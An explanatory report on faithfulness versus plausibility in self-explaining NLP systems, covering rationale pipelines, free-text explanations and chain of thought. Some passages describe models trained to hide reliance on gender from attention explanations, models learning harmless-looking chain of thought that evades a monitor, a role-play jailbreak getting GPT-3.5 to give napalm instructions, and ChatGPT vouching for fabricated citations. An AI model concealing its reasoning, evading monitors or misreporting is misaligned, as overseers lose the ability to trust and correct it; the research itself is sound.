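# Faithfulness and plausibility in self-explaining NLP systems

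## What self-explaining systems are and why they face a dilemma

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, such as programs that classify film reviews as positive or negative, or predict whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these systems are now neural networks, which return an answer without showing how they reached it. A self-explaining system outputs an explanation as part of making its prediction. Given a film review, it might return "negative" with the explanation that the acting was terrible.

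The alternative is to apply a separate explanation tool to a finished model. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple stand-in model to the finished one and uses it to score how much each input word mattered. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc because they come after the prediction and from outside the model. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, contrasts them with the "built-in" explanations of self-explaining systems.

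Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified, so a built-in explanation should not be assumed to be more truthful than a post-hoc one. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which a network draws more on some words than on others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies cast doubt on the practice.

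### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it represents the process that produced the prediction. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how closely it matches the explanation a person would give. Both are separate from whether the prediction is correct, since a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful explanation of how it reached that answer.

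Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of every weight in the network would be completely faithful, but no reader would learn anything from it. A developer could also ask people which words they would rely on and present their answers as the model's explanation, which would be completely plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An implausible explanation is therefore hard to interpret. If it attributes a verdict on a film to the words "the" and "a", the explanation may be false, or the model may really depend on those words.

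Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms, while a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Researchers often also measure simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output.

### Highlights, sentences and two datasets

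Explanations in this field come in two main forms. An extractive rationale, or highlight, consists of words selected from the input, while a free-text rationale is an explanation in the system's own sentences. Highlights are easy to score because a researcher can count the words that both the system and a human annotator selected, but they can only repeat what the input contains. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this limit with a sentence about a city government that denied protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no span of the sentence contains that reason.

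Much of the research on free-text rationales uses two datasets, and one of them concerns natural language inference. In this task, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to it. Crowd workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered for the label, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Workers often fell back on formulas that just repeated the two sentences, so the team filtered these out and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. The team then graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and still found an error rate of 9.62%.

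The other dataset, CoS-E, covers multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected highlights and short explanations for an existing question set, CommonsenseQA. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun" and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Questions have three answer choices in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. CoS-E is noisier than e-SNLI. For example, Narang and colleagues found that on a question about something you fill with ink, one worker justified the answer "printer" with the words "health complications".

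In both datasets, the workers knew the correct answer and explained why it was correct. They had no model in front of them, so they could not have been describing one. A system that learns from these explanations learns how people justify correct answers.

### Three designs

Systems that generate explanations differ in what depends on what. Lyu and colleagues sort them into three designs.

In a predict-then-explain system, one component chooses the label and another then writes a justification for it. Camburu and colleagues built one for e-SNLI, in which a classifier picks the label and a text generator starts from that label and writes an explanation. Accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same classifier without explanations. But the label does not depend on the explanation, so the survey does not consider this design any more faithful than a post-hoc tool.

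In an explain-then-predict system, which this report calls a pipeline, one model writes or selects the explanation and a second model predicts from that explanation alone. Developers describe the design as faithful by construction because the prediction can depend only on the explanation. This guarantee is incomplete, but it is the strongest that any of the three designs offers.

The remaining systems produce the label and the explanation jointly, and neither output has to depend solely on the other. The simplest is a joint model, also called a self-rationalizing model, in which a single network outputs both. Narang and colleagues built one, WT5, by further training T5, a language model that Google had already trained on web text. When an input begins with the word "explain", WT5 produces a label followed by a reason, as one string of text. The survey also includes here any system whose predictor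 sees both the explanation and the input. Rajani and colleagues built one for CommonsenseQA, in which a language model writes an explanation from the question and the answer choices, and a classifier then reads the question and the explanation together. Because the classifier still sees the question, it can ignore the explanation.

Today's large language models belong with the joint designs, although nobody had to build an explainer for them, because they generate a reason when a user asks for one. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) count as self-explanations a list of the input words that mattered most, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the answer, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A reason given after the answer resembles predict-then-explain within one network.

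In chain of thought, the model writes its steps before its answer, as in a pipeline, but the question is still part of its input when it generates the answer. For example, if asked how many apples John has left after giving away two of his five, the model may write a line for each step and then "3", but nothing forces the "3" to come from those lines. Lyu and colleagues therefore find that ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee faithfulness. Experiments are needed to tell whether the written steps drive the answer in a given case, and their results vary. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

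### One example worked through

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a yellow safety swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The correct label is neutral, because the two may or may not be mother and daughter. The crowd worker's explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

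Suppose someone builds a model from two parts. The first part picks the label. It reads only the hypothesis and outputs "neutral" whenever the hypothesis has more than nine words and attaches an adjective to a person. This hypothesis has eleven words and describes a mother as "young", so the label is neutral. The second part has learned from e-SNLI how people write explanations. It reads the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and prints the crowd worker's explanation word for word.

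The answer is right, and the explanation is fully plausible because a person wrote it. It is also unfaithful, because the part of the model that chose the label never received the word "child" and so could not have compared it with "daughter". If the premise instead said that a young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing, a reader who believed the explanation would expect the label to change to entailment, but the model would still output "neutral". A faithful explanation would have mentioned the length of the hypothesis and the word "young". Nobody would accept that as a reason for the label, but a developer would see at once what was wrong with the model.

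The constructed model is cruder than anything in use, but its shortcut is realistic. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses with the premises removed. It got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The cues came from how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. To write a neutral one, workers tended to add a detail that the premise left open, so neutral hypotheses have more modifiers and are longer, with a median of nine words. Full models that read both sentences relied on the same cues. The best of the three tested scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues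 in inference data written by language models as well as by people. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model still treated words such as "nobody" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

Camburu and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They trained two models that saw only the hypothesis, one to predict labels and another to write explanations. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, while the second's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. They concluded that spurious cues help much less in producing a correct explanation than in producing a correct label. This is reasonable, and the swing pair supports it, since "child" and "woman" occur only in the premise. But the result concerns models that never see the premise. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association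 Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, observe that a large joint model could learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without relying on shared information for both tasks. A good explanation would then show that some part of the network had processed the premise, but not that the label came from that part.

### The dilemma

A developer who wants to rule out the constructed model can restrict the design so that the explanation has to drive the answer, but this can lower accuracy. When Camburu and colleagues rebuilt their system as a pipeline, accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.59%, or to 81.71% with a stronger explanation generator. The drop is modest, and it comes from one dataset and an older kind of network. Rajani and colleagues found that generated explanations raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but their classifier also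 read the question, so the gain is little evidence of how well a classifier would do with only the explanation.

Restriction also limits the form an explanation can take. In a pipeline, the explanation must be sufficient, meaning enough on its own to reach the prediction. A phrase from a film review often is. For tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that highlights cannot be sufficient, and a free-text rationale may not be either. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense as a reply to a question, but a pipeline's second model does not receive the question.

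The developer can instead leave the generator unconstrained and train it on human explanations. This works very well when the goal is to produce explanations like those people write. Narang and colleagues showed crowd workers an input, a label and an explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. On e-SNLI, the workers approved 90% of the explanations from the largest WT5 model and 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. But the training rewards WT5 for reproducing what a person wrote and never compares the explanation with the computation that led to the label, so the constructed model's explainer would get a perfect score on the swing pair.

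Better training data would not obviously fix this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply faithful explanations to train on. Jacovi and Goldberg also write that plausibility dominates in generators trained on human explanations and that faithfulness is not guaranteed. Narang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that their own system, WT5, offers only a surface-level improvement in interpretability and "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

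Methods that secure faithfulness therefore tend to reduce accuracy or expressiveness, while methods that secure plausibility do not ensure faithfulness. Researchers have encountered this tension in practice, but they dispute whether it is unavoidable. Lyu and colleagues call it "intrinsic", but their two extreme cases show only that an explanation can have one property without the other. An explanation can also have both. A model that did label the swing pair neutral because a child need not be a daughter could print the same sentence, and the sentence would be true of that model. The difficulty is telling that model from the constructed one when their answers and explanations are identical.

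## The case against explanations that convince without being faithful

The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how people use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. The faithfulness of the explanation then has legal consequences, so a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario".

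They do not explain why a convincing but unfaithful explanation would be worse than the alternatives, but a comparison helps. Suppose the model's score depends mostly on the defendant's neighborhood, while the explanation lists two earlier convictions. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the neighborhood, so the judge could have disregarded the score. With no explanation, the judge would at least know that the basis for the score was unknown. An explanation that highlighted only commas would make the judge suspicious. The two convictions, however, give the judge a reason to rely on the score without looking further.

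An unfaithful highlight also harms the defendant by making the decision harder to dispute. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two ways to use a highlight to dispute a model's decision. A person can object that the model wrongly ignored words outside the highlight, or that the highlighted words do not support the outcome. Both objections depend on the highlight being faithful. In the example, the defendant's lawyer would argue about the convictions and never raise the neighborhood.

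### A false explanation that helps

Jacovi and Goldberg also invented a case in which an unfaithful explanation helps its user. The explanation is a heat map, which is supposed to score each input word by its importance to the prediction. Instead, the map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong.

They give no numbers, but suppose the model is a binary classifier, which chooses between two labels, and is right on 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts every answer scores 80. Another user notices the pattern, keeps the answer when the map shows content words and reverses it when the map shows punctuation. This keeps the 80 correct answers and corrects the 20 wrong ones, because there are only two labels, so this user scores 100.

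Yet the highlighted words are random in every case and have nothing to do with the classifier's decisions, so user performance does not show faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that testing explanations by how well people perform with them measures the correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right.

They add that any such correlation will improve the user's performance, but a user who reverses the answers where punctuation appears will improve only if it appears on more wrong answers than right ones. If punctuation appeared on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the 80 right ones, the user would score 90. If it appeared on 10 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones, it would still be more common among the errors, but the user would score 70, which is worse than the 80 they would get by ignoring the map.

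The example also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, which limits the case against such explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but the user of the heat map acts on one a hundred times without a mistake. The type of word highlighted helps this user, even though the map's claim that those words drove the answer is false. A developer who believed that claim would try to repair the classifier by changing how it handles commas. Such a system is unlikely in practice, because with two labels, an explainer that could flag every error would have enough information to give every right answer.

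### High stakes

An unfaithful explanation can also hide something that its readers would object to. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from a short biography and penalized them for placing attention weight on gendered words such as "she" or "Mr." The classifiers still used gender and stayed about as accurate, but their attention weights no longer revealed this reliance. In a small study, people who saw highlights made from those weights did not suspect that gender had influenced the predictions. Pruthi and colleagues warn that a developer could mislead a regulator this way. They studied deliberate deception, so their result does not show how often explanations hide such things by accident.

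Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model further trained on historical medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation for a prediction cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which a physician would find reasonable, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the last visit or the day of the week of the appointment. The physician accepts the prediction without further scrutiny and may treat the patient wrongly. A faithful explanation would have looked absurd, so the physician would have known to ignore the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that clinical systems need faithful explanations even when these are implausible, and that systems used in finance and law need faithful explanations too.

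Agarwal and colleagues also offer a real exchange with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. It refused a request for instructions to make napalm and listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It then complied when the same request was framed as a role-play about a dead grandmother, although the request still contained the word "napalm". They conclude that the refusal did not really depend on the chemical. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a refusal can depend on a word without depending on it alone. But a user who read the explanation as a description of a reliable safeguard would have been wrong.

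Engineers can be misled as well. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a self-driving car whose vision system mistakes a cyclist for a static sign. The car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues object to treating chain of thought as an interpretability method in its own right. Using an automated search, they estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it this way. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems. These counts reflect what researchers claimed about their systems and are not evidence that anyone was harmed.

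Both groups acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. Agarwal and colleagues consider a student who asks for 5! (5 factorial). The model may simply have memorized the answer, but saying so would teach the student nothing, while "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120" would show how to calculate it. Barez and colleagues report a similar view about medicine. If a model copies the correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine, the justification could still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that doctors may come to trust such a system too much, and that the textbook reasoning could mask systematic errors.

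These cases differ in whether the reader can check the answer without relying on the model. The student can do the multiplication, and the doctor can compare the textbook reasoning with the patient in the room. In both cases the explanation works as an argument for the answer, and an argument can be good regardless of what produced it. But the judge cannot check whether the defendant will offend again, and the physician cannot check a risk of future epilepsy. They can assess only the basis of the prediction, which an unfaithful explanation misrepresents, so the case for requiring faithfulness is strongest there. User studies are needed to find out how often people trust such explanations too much.

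### The argument from training

These dangers would matter less if plausible explanations were usually faithful, but the way developers train language models gives one reason to doubt that they are. A model first learns to continue trillions of words of text, mostly written by people, so it learns to write what a person would write. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's responses and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Agarwal and colleagues argue that raters reward responses that seem coherent to them, so RLHF in effect optimizes for plausibility.

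As with WT5, neither stage checks an explanation against the computation, so a true explanation and a false one that are equally convincing earn the same reward. Training can also favor the false explanation. For example, the model that labeled the swing pair neutral because the hypothesis was long and contained the word "young" might produce two explanations, one describing this shortcut and one saying that a child need not be a daughter. A rater would prefer the second, and training on such ratings would teach the model to conceal the shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that RLHF may conflict with faithfulness in this way. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues that comes close to demonstrating it. When the training reward included a monitor's judgment of the model's chain of thought, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out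 the strategies the monitor was meant to detect.

This argument about incentives shows that training does not reward faithfulness as such, but a model could still be faithful as a by-product. If it reaches its answers in roughly the way people do, explanations learned from people will be roughly true of it. The argument also applies less directly to reasoning that a model learned to write because it led to correct answers. Developers now train many models with rewards for the final answer, and when the reward does not depend on the reasoning text, the model is under less pressure to write reasoning that pleases a reader.

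### The argument from access

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the problem goes deeper than training. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the system generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one word after another. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's weights or the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) that produced the answer. Sarkar concludes that if the model cannot access this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. He thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no essential difference, although the request for one can then affect the other.

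Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers treated the model as an authority on its own output, and the same mistake leads people to accept its explanations, although ChatGPT's answer in this case was a false statement about the world rather than an unfaithful account of a computation. Sarkar would keep exoplanations but have systems present them with a disclaimer, as material to help users think critically about an answer.

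The argument depends on its "if" clause being true. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that the same weights produce both the prediction and the explanation, so the model could in principle have access to all the logic behind the prediction. Through attention, current language models can also draw on intermediate results from the computation for earlier words, not just the words themselves, so some trace of how the answer came about is available when the model writes its explanation. The model may not use that trace to describe itself, however, and Madsen and colleagues saw little evidence in 2024 that self-explanations relate to the model's actual reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who repeat Sarkar's argument, conclude only that genuine introspection is unlikely.

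An explanation can also be accurate without any access to the model's internals. A model might correctly infer how it reached an answer, as an outside observer would. Sarkar counts LIME as a genuine explanation of a mechanism, although LIME only changes the input and records how the output changes, without reading the model's weights. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) studied the words that models such as ChatGPT list as important when they judge the sentiment of a text. By Sarkar's account, these lists performed comparably to LIME, an exception to the generally poor results for self-explanations. LIME's own explanations are only approximations, so this is a modest standard, but explanations with no connection to the model's behavior should have met it only by luck.

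The argument is weakest for chain of thought that precedes the answer, because the written steps may be part of the process that produces the answer rather than a report on a hidden one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for difficult problems and say researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

Barez and colleagues mainly argue that a neural network processes many things in parallel, while text presents one step at a time. This argument would apply even to a model with perfect access to itself. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the memorized answer, recognize an entry in the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division. An explanation that describes long division would omit most of this. They suspect that the mismatch will persist in larger models, though they note that most of the evidence comes from smaller ones.

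Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful. This seems right, since any explanation short enough to read omits most of the computation, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure faithfulness in degrees. But some omissions are worse than others. An explanation that leaves out the defendant's neighborhood misleads the judge about the one thing that matters, whereas nobody is misled if it skips a redundant route to 8. Barez and colleagues also set a higher bar than most researchers, because they require a faithful chain of thought to reason correctly as well as to reflect the model's process, so an accurate account of bad reasoning would count as unfaithful.

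The access argument therefore shows that even a fluent self-explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, but not that self-explanations are false. Researchers have to test that experimentally, for example by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

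## Building faithfulness into the design

A developer can try to guarantee faithfulness by building a system that has to get its answer from its explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this approach in criminal justice, healthcare and other fields where a bad prediction can do serious harm.

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any such explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is right 90% of the time, its user can't tell which 10% to distrust. An imitation can also match the original's predictions for different reasons. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied. An imitation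 could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions, and a defendant could be told that race was the reason when the original model never used it.

Her alternative is a model simple enough for people to follow, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. She describes a model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes. It predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in the American justice system that requires more than 130 inputs. She calls it a myth that developers must always give up accuracy to get interpretability.

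The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems because it concerns explanations of a whole model. An explanation of one decision can leave out most of the model and still be true. Rudin also bases her claim about accuracy mainly on structured data, in which each input means something by itself, as a person's age does. In text, what a word such as "young" implies about a label depends on the rest of the sentence and on the premise. The designs NLP researchers have tried keep the neural network but restrict what it can read.

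### Selecting the words first

For highlights, the restricted design is a pipeline with two parts. A selector reads the whole input x, a text of n words, and outputs a mask h, which is a list of n zeros and ones. A predictor then sees only the words marked 1:

h = select(x)

answer = predict(h ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item, so a 0 deletes a word and a 1 keeps it. If x is "The acting was terrible" and h is (0, 1, 0, 1), the predictor receives "acting terrible" and must label the review from those two words. Researchers accept the highlight as faithful because nothing else reaches the predictor.

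Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a system without any human highlights. The selector had to learn which words mattered from the correct answers alone, so they trained both parts together to minimize a single cost:

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error between the predicted rating ŷ and the true rating y. The second penalizes long highlights by counting the selected words, and the third penalizes scattered ones by counting the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1. Without these penalties, the selector could select the entire text, and the system would be an ordinary classifier. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and Lei and colleagues made λ₂ twice λ₁. In an eight-word text, the masks 00111000 and 01010100 both keep three words, but the first switches twice and the second six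 times, so their penalties are 7λ₁ and 15λ₁.

Minimizing this cost is difficult. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each guided by how the cost responds, but a word is either in the highlight or out of it. Trying every mask is hopeless too, since a text of n words has 2ⁿ of them and the reviews in this study averaged about 145 words. Lei and colleagues had the selector give each word a probability, sampled a few masks from those probabilities, and computed the cost of each. They relied on an identity:

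∇ E[cost] = E[cost × ∇ log p(h | x)]

The left side gives the direction in which to adjust the selector. The right side is an average, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. In effect, training moves probability away from masks with high loss. The estimate is noisy because each mask gets a single overall loss, which doesn't identify the word responsible.

They tested the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. Beers that score well on one aspect usually score well on the others, which could lead a model to confuse the aspects, so they used a subset in which the ratings varied more independently. The selector's words came from sentences that annotators had assigned to the right aspect 96.3% of the time for look, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Choosing words by attention weights gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These figures are evidence of plausibility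 because they measure agreement with people, while the claim to faithfulness is based entirely on the design.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no mask with gates that ordinary training can adjust. To set a word's gate, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1, rescales it to a range such as −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The selector chooses two parameters per word that shape the distribution of the random number. When both are 0.5, the gate is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Otherwise it falls between 0 and 1, where it varies smoothly with the parameters, so the system can calculate how a small change in the selector would affect the training loss.

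This scheme also gives an exact formula for the expected number of selected words. A developer can therefore set a target, such as 13% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty until the selector reaches it. Lei and colleagues had to find suitable weights by trial and error. Precision on the beer reviews rose to 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%, but the highlights are slightly less clean because a gate of 0.4 lets a weakened version of a word through.

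In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that both systems were hard to train. The selectors tended to end up choosing all of the text or none of it. Results for Lei and colleagues' system also varied with the random starting point. On a set of short sentences labeled positive or negative, one version's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 over five runs.

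The difficulty came from training the two parts together, since each has to learn from the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues built a system called FRESH that trains them one after the other. First, an ordinary classifier learns to label full texts. FRESH then scores how much each word mattered to that classifier, using attention weights or a similar measure, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of the text. Finally, a separate classifier learns to label texts from the kept words alone, and its label is the system's answer. Attention weights may misrepresent the first classifier, but the scores need not be faithful because that classifier does not give the answer.

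On full-length film reviews, the best version of FRESH scored 0.94, against 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. The gap was wider on short sentences, 0.81 against 0.90, which is unsurprising because the sentences average 17 words and FRESH keeps a fifth of them. FRESH beat the system of Lei and colleagues on four of five datasets and roughly tied on the fifth.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH shows which words the final classifier read, but not why the system selected them or what the classifier did with them. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps for images. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog, so knowing which part of the image the network used tells the user very little about why it produced a given label.

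### Writing the reason first

Camburu and colleagues applied the pipeline design to free text, with one network writing the explanation and a second predicting the label from it. Label accuracy fell by about two points, but they judged 64.27% of the better pipeline's explanations correct and 49.8% of the simpler one's, compared with 34.68% when the system chose the label first. They chose the predict-then-explain system's settings for label accuracy and the pipelines' settings for text quality, which may explain part of the gain.

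The second network can reliably predict the label only if the explanation reveals it. Some explanations don't. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "Nobody is in the park." However, a classifier given only the human explanations in e-SNLI predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time.

Camburu and colleagues treated this as a reason to think the pipeline would work, but Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, see a problem in it. To explain the correct label, the first network has to infer it before writing anything. People also phrase their explanations differently for each label, so the second network may only need to recognize the phrasing. This is label leakage, in which an explanation's wording gives away the answer without conveying any reason for it.

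Suppose that, for the swing pair, the first network settles on "neutral" because the hypothesis is long and contains "young", and then writes that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". The words "does not imply" are enough for the second network to answer "neutral". The second network received only the explanation, as the design requires, but the explanation is as unfaithful as it was in the constructed model.

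Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, doesn't choose a label before generating explanations. Three generators each write an explanation, one for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral, whether or not the label fits. Another model then scores the explanations and picks the label. For the swing pair, the entailment generator might write that a woman standing behind a child in a swing must be the child's mother, and the scoring model would have to give that explanation a low score.

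In some versions the scoring model sees only the explanations, while in others it also sees the premise and the hypothesis. On SNLI, the explanation-only versions scored between 84.13% and 88.11%, and the versions that also saw the sentences reached almost 91%. A comparable classifier that does not depend on explanations scored 91.49%. The explanation-only versions lost much more accuracy on a different inference dataset, on which the systems had not been trained. They scored between 55% and 61% there, compared with about 79% for the classifier that does not depend on explanations.

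When the scoring model also receives the sentences as input, it may ignore the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar tried to prevent this by having it score each explanation separately, so that ignoring them all would give every label the same score. But the model can still identify an entailment explanation from its phrasing, ignore what it claims, and use the sentences to score whether entailment is the right label. Kumar and Talukdar therefore also trained the model to give lower scores to explanations taken from other sentence pairs.

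They then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by replacing each one with a random explanation for the same label. Without the extra training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 88.1% in one version, so the model had relied on little more than the phrasing. With the extra training, it fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the one in three expected by chance. Deleting the explanations brought both systems down to 33.8%, so that test alone would have missed the difference. Kumar and Talukdar had trained NILE on mismatches like those in the replacement test, and they accept that it may have learned other shortcuts. Wiegreffe and colleagues have since measured further weaknesses in free-text pipelines.

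### Running the explanation as a program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer program as the explanation, so a second model doesn't have to interpret free text. A language model translates the question into a program, for example in Python, and a deterministic solver runs it, so the same program always produces the same answer. For the question about John's apples, the program might set "apples" to 5 and "given" to 2 and then subtract. The "3" then comes from the subtraction, which an ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee.

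*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that this design, Faithful CoT, was more accurate than standard chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. One likely reason is that the solver does not make errors in arithmetic or logic, so the language model has less to get right.

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same division of labor for logic problems and describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition conflates faithfulness with correctness. If the language model mistakenly wrote 5 + 2, the solver would return 7, and the program would still be a faithful account of how the system reached the wrong answer. A reader could also spot the mistake immediately, which is an advantage over inspecting a network's weights.

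The program does not show why the language model wrote a plus sign. This matters little for the question about apples, because the reader can compare the program with the question, but it would matter a great deal to the judge. A defendant's neighborhood could lead a language model to write a rule that rates anyone with two earlier convictions as high risk. The rule would produce the score, but the neighborhood would appear nowhere in the program.

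Translation also limits the kinds of question such systems can handle. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a problem in which anyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. The solver cannot conclude that Harry gains knowledge unless the translation adds that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, which people take for granted. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which a system translates the problem several times and takes the most common answer. The explanation is then harder to identify, since different programs may have produced that answer.

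Some newer methods for large language models keep the formal notation but make the answer less dependent on it. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025), the model is prompted to list the variables in a problem, restate the question in symbols, and solve it step by step in those symbols. Because no separate solver runs the steps, the answer may not depend on them. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) uses a solver to prepare training data. It converts written solutions into symbolic form, runs them, and keeps those that reach the known answer. This removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but a model trained on the rest could still learn to write out reasoning without following it.

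A different approach is to label individual reasoning steps as faithful or unfaithful. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes an annotation prompt that supplies the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and its chain of thought. The prompt also allows the label "uncertain" when the text alone is not enough to decide. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, "uncertain" should be the usual label, because a plausible but unfaithful step can read exactly like a faithful one.

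### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg make the most detailed objection to these designs in their paper on social attribution. They accept that the predictor sees only the highlighted words, but argue that readers misinterpret what this means.

One kind of failure, called a Trojan explanation, carries information about the answer in a form that readers would not expect. Suppose a selector works out whether a review is positive or negative, then highlights words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor can learn to read the label from the position of the highlight and ignore the words. A reader who sees "the second half of" highlighted would learn nothing, although the highlight did determine the answer.

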